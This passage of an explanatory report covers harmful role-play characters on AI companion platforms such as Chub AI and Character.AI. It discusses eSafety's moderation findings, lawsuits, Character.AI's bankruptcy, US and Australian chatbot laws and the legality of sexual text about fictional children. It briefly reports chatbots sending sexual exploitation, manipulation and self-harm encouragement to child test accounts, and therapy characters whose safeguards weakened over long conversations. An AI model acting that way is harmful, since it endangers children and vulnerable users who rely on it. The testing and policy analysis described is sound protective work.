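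Siegel told CyberScoop that harmful characters on sites like Character.AI probably had more to do with the platforms' lack of resources and experience than with malice. Later reporting by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) partly supports him, as it found many solo developers and small teams among the dozens of platforms it reviewed. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife, said they read the flagged content themselves. But another developer, Minh Luong, said that the incentives all favour apps that keep people using them for longer. Small size also doesn't explain why Chub AI left up thousands of characters that its own search could find.

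### What Australia learned about Chub AI and Character.AI

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, published the best account of how any of the five platforms Graphika studied worked internally. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chub AI and two companion apps outside Graphika's study, Chai and Nomi. The companies had to explain how they protected children or risk penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* summarises their answers for July to September 2025, which the regulator did not verify.

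| | Chub AI | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety staff | None | 37, including 16 moderators |
| Underlying models | All community-tuned | 33% its own, 52% commercially tuned, 15% community-tuned |
| Checks on users' messages for new child sexual exploitation material | List of banned words, on 56% of models | Automated checks on all models |
| Checks on users' messages for self-harm | None | Automated checks on all models |
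| Checks on models' replies | None | Automated checks on all text, image and video models |
| Confirmed reports of child sexual exploitation material | 47 | 1,527 |

Community-tuned models are models that volunteers have trained further and shared, so a platform may not know what training material the volunteers used. Chub AI said it chose models it believed were less likely to produce adult content, but it had no way to check the models' output. It also made no changes in response to its own safety tests.

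Character.AI has many users who can complain and moderators who can confirm the complaints, so its much larger number of confirmed reports doesn't mean that it had more abuse material. All 47 of Chub AI's confirmed reports came from trusted flaggers, people or organisations with recognised expertise in harmful content, and all concerned drawings. Chub AI therefore confirmed no reports about text in three months, although its terms banned using the service to generate child sexual exploitation material and Graphika had found thousands of labelled cards there that January. This is consistent with its founder's earlier statement that he moderated pictures but not the text behind the role-play.

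Character.AI's answers also showed gaps. When its software detected new child exploitation material in a user's message, the company did not suspend the user or report the message to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. It did suspend or ban users when such material appeared in the model's replies.

Chub AI left Australia before eSafety issued the notices on 16 October 2025. According to its answers, it blocked all explicit characters there in July. Some searches then brought up a message that cited Australian law and suggested a way around the restriction. On 1 October it blocked the whole country. A later eSafety press release lists the withdrawal among the changes that followed the notice process, but the notice can't have caused it. Earlier contact with the regulator may have, since eSafety also says the company withdrew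 while the two were discussing what Australia expected of it.

The block did not remove any characters from the site, and it affected few children. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, only 0.4% (about eight children) had ever used Chub AI, and 5% had ever used Character.AI.

The other three companies changed their services after the notices. Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia and removed chat for under-18s there in early 2026. Chai ended free chat, and Nomi promised better age checks. Since 9 March 2026, Australian codes have required companies either to stop their companion chatbots from generating sexually explicit material or to use age checks to keep children from accessing it. A company that ignores a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

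### Character.AI after the lawsuits

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). That article links the reforms to the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. Futurism also attributes the company's promises of reform to lawsuits and press reports about poor moderation. Graphika's report may have added to that pressure, but neither account names it as a cause.

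Two more states sued Character.AI after the new policy, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). Kentucky sued in January 2026, alleging that the company used addictive design to hook minors, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a character that presented itself as a psychiatrist.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*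 (2026). It also said there that the service would keep running and that user data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

Researchers and reporters kept finding harmful characters during this period. In a September 2025 test, ParentsTogether Action (2025) used child accounts on Character.AI and recorded sexual exploitation, emotional manipulation, encouragement of violence or self-harm, other mental health risks and hate speech. It counted every harmful reply separately, so one bad conversation could add many to the total. Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, responded in Futurism that such testing "does not mirror typical user behavior". His objection is fair if the count is used to measure how often children receive such replies, but it doesn't explain why the service sent them to child accounts at all.

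In a Mashable article that Creative Collaboration reposted, a company spokesperson also called the word "grooming" a "harmful misnomer" because the exchange doesn't take place between two people. The objection to the word is reasonable, but a child can still read the same sexual messages.

Adult testers had similar results in 2026. Testers for the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) talked to therapy characters on Character.AI. The characters at first discouraged harmful steps such as stopping medication abruptly, but these safeguards weakened as the conversations went on. Futurism used simple keyword searches to find school-shooter characters on Character.AI, more than a year after Gizmodo reported on the same kind of character. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found harmful characters on smaller platforms, where users often only had to tick a box to pass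 the age check.

Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented Sewell Setzer's mother, told the Bureau that small competitors were rushing to capture Character.AI's former users, which she called "a race to the bottom". If she is right, some of the teenagers who left Character.AI now use services with even fewer safeguards. These tests used different methods from Graphika's, so they don't show whether the total number of harmful characters has risen or fallen since January 2025.

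### Who used Graphika's findings

A commentary in Tech Policy Press makes the clearest use of the report in a policy argument, citing Graphika's count of more than 10,000 chatbots as a reason for legislation. The commentary is mainly about chatbots that send sexual messages to children. It presents Graphika's finding as a further example, although that finding is about chatbots that portray children, which is a different problem.

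Official action on chatbots has mostly cited evidence other than Graphika's report or targeted companies other than the five platforms in it. In a letter dated 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). According to 404 Media, the letter cites reporting by the Wall Street Journal and Reuters on Meta's chatbots and internal policies. Character.AI was the only one of Graphika's five platforms to receive the letter, and the only one to receive an order in the inquiry into companion chatbots that the US Federal Trade Commission opened in September 2025. Chub AI, which accounted for nearly all the sexualized minor personas in Graphika's count, received neither.

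The Australian regulator questioned Chub AI, but it didn't mention Graphika in its announcement of the notices or in its findings. The main text of the JCOTS study doesn't mention Graphika either. Officials may have read *Character Flaws* without citing it, but there is no evidence that it led to any of these actions.

Mashable's article of 5 March 2025, the day *Character Flaws* came out, already mentioned a new California bill on children's addiction to chatbots. This was almost certainly SB 243, which became one of the first American laws on companion chatbots later that year. The report could therefore have influenced the bill's amendments, but not the decision to propose it.

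### Laws about child users and characters that portray children

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must not produce sexually explicit material for them, must tell them that it isn't human, and must suggest a break every three hours. According to JCOTS, at least seven other states have modelled proposals on this law.

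Such a law could help a 15-year-old who talks to a self-harm character. But a law on self-harm may not cover eating-disorder characters unless it specifically includes eating disorders. HB 635, one of two bills that Virginia considered in 2026, would have barred minors from companion chatbots capable of encouraging eating disorders, self-harm or violence.

Neither California's rule on sexual material nor Virginia's ban would apply to an adult in sexual role-play with a character that portrays a child, and an adult would pass an age check. *Character Flaws* doesn't establish how old the users of such characters were, and its largest finding concerns the age of the character. Laws on operators also don't cover someone who runs a downloaded character on a private computer.

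American lawmakers focused on child users partly for political reasons. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS says several states concentrated on minors for this reason. The best-known deaths had also involved teenage users, so lawmakers had specific families and products in mind.

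Some bills would also have left out small platforms. Virginia's other bill, SB 796, covered only operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide. A threshold like this spares small firms the cost of compliance, but it would also exempt many of the services run by one or two people that the Bureau described.

### Is the role-play itself illegal?

Siegel told Fast Company that what these communities produce "in many instances, is child sexual abuse material", and Graphika repeated the remark in its round-up of coverage. Whether text legally counts as such material depends on the country.

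Australian law comes closest to his description. eSafety's definition of child sexual exploitation and abuse material includes text as well as images and video. Australian criminal law also covers material made by AI. A written scene that sexualizes a fictional child can therefore be unlawful whatever the user's age. Companion services must report such material when they find it.

In England and Wales, the main offences concern pictures. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs and images that look like photographs, and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 extends to drawings. For text, prosecutors can use the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which covers writing that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. That law punishes publishing such material but not reading it in private. In *R v GS* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that sending obscene text to one other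 person in an online chat could count as publication. Someone typing to a chatbot may not be sending text to another person, so the user's legal position is uncertain. A platform that displays the card and delivers the replies looks more like a publisher.

American federal law on child pornography also deals with images. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images made without any real child. Congress responded in 2003 by passing a narrower law against obscene images of minors, including drawings. Text falls under general obscenity law, which requires a jury to find that the work appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive and has no serious value.

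Juries sometimes convict on text alone. In *United States v. Arthur*, a federal jury in Texas convicted a man who ran a website of written stories about child sexual abuse, and an appeals court upheld most of the verdict in 2022. The case weakens the suggestion by Chub AI's founder that his site is safe because it resembles a fan fiction library. It doesn't settle the legal position of chatbot platforms, because a model writes the replies. JCOTS notes a continuing debate over whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech and whether users have a right to receive it.

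### Bans, age checks and the bills of 2026

Several campaign groups want to keep children off companion apps altogether. Common Sense Media, a children's media group, tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and others with Stanford specialists and concluded in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that nobody under 18 should use them. Its representative, Robbie Torney, told a US Senate hearing that minor tweaks and voluntary commitments would not solve the problem (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). NCOSE argues in *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* that companies should first have to prove their products safe. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require age verification for AI companions and ban minors from using them.

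JCOTS describes several problems with this approach. Age checks can require companies to collect more data about children, and users can get around many of them. Age is also only a rough guide to maturity. Some teenagers benefit from companions. In one survey, nearly 40% of teenage users said they had used social skills in real life that they had practised with a chatbot. A ban on companion apps would also miss most of the chatbots that teenagers use. In another survey, 59% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT and only 9% had used Character.AI.

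JCOTS therefore recommends rules for all chatbots, based on their design. By default, a chatbot would not engage in sexual or romantic conversation, and users would need an account to unlock it. JCOTS argues that a separate legal category for companions makes little sense, but in one study it cites, companion chatbots responded appropriately to simulated teenage emergencies only 22.2% of the time, compared with more than 80% for general-purpose chatbots. That gap is a good reason for stricter rules on companions, even if every chatbot also needs some basic safeguards.

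Other proposals focus more on what companies allow. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots affect violence against women and girls. An accompanying opinion article in Live Science, *AI chatbots are turbocharging violence against women and girls*, points out that many chatbots still generate grooming and sexual abuse scenarios that their platforms forbid, and that some companies don't actively look for violations. Requiring companies to look for violations would do more to limit Chub AI's labelled characters than an age check would, provided that the platform's rules or the law clearly prohibited those characters.

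State legislators introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July. Ten of the new laws have specific provisions for minors. Most of the proposals resemble SB 243, with reminders that the chatbot isn't human, procedures for users in crisis and limits on sexual content for children. Virginia's legislature sent its two bills to JCOTS for study instead of passing them, and in August JCOTS recommended that lawmakers try again.

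Congress had passed no chatbot law by then. The GUARD Act had been introduced but had not advanced. The House had passed the broader Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, whose chatbot provisions would require crisis information and break reminders for minors, so they too would protect children as users.
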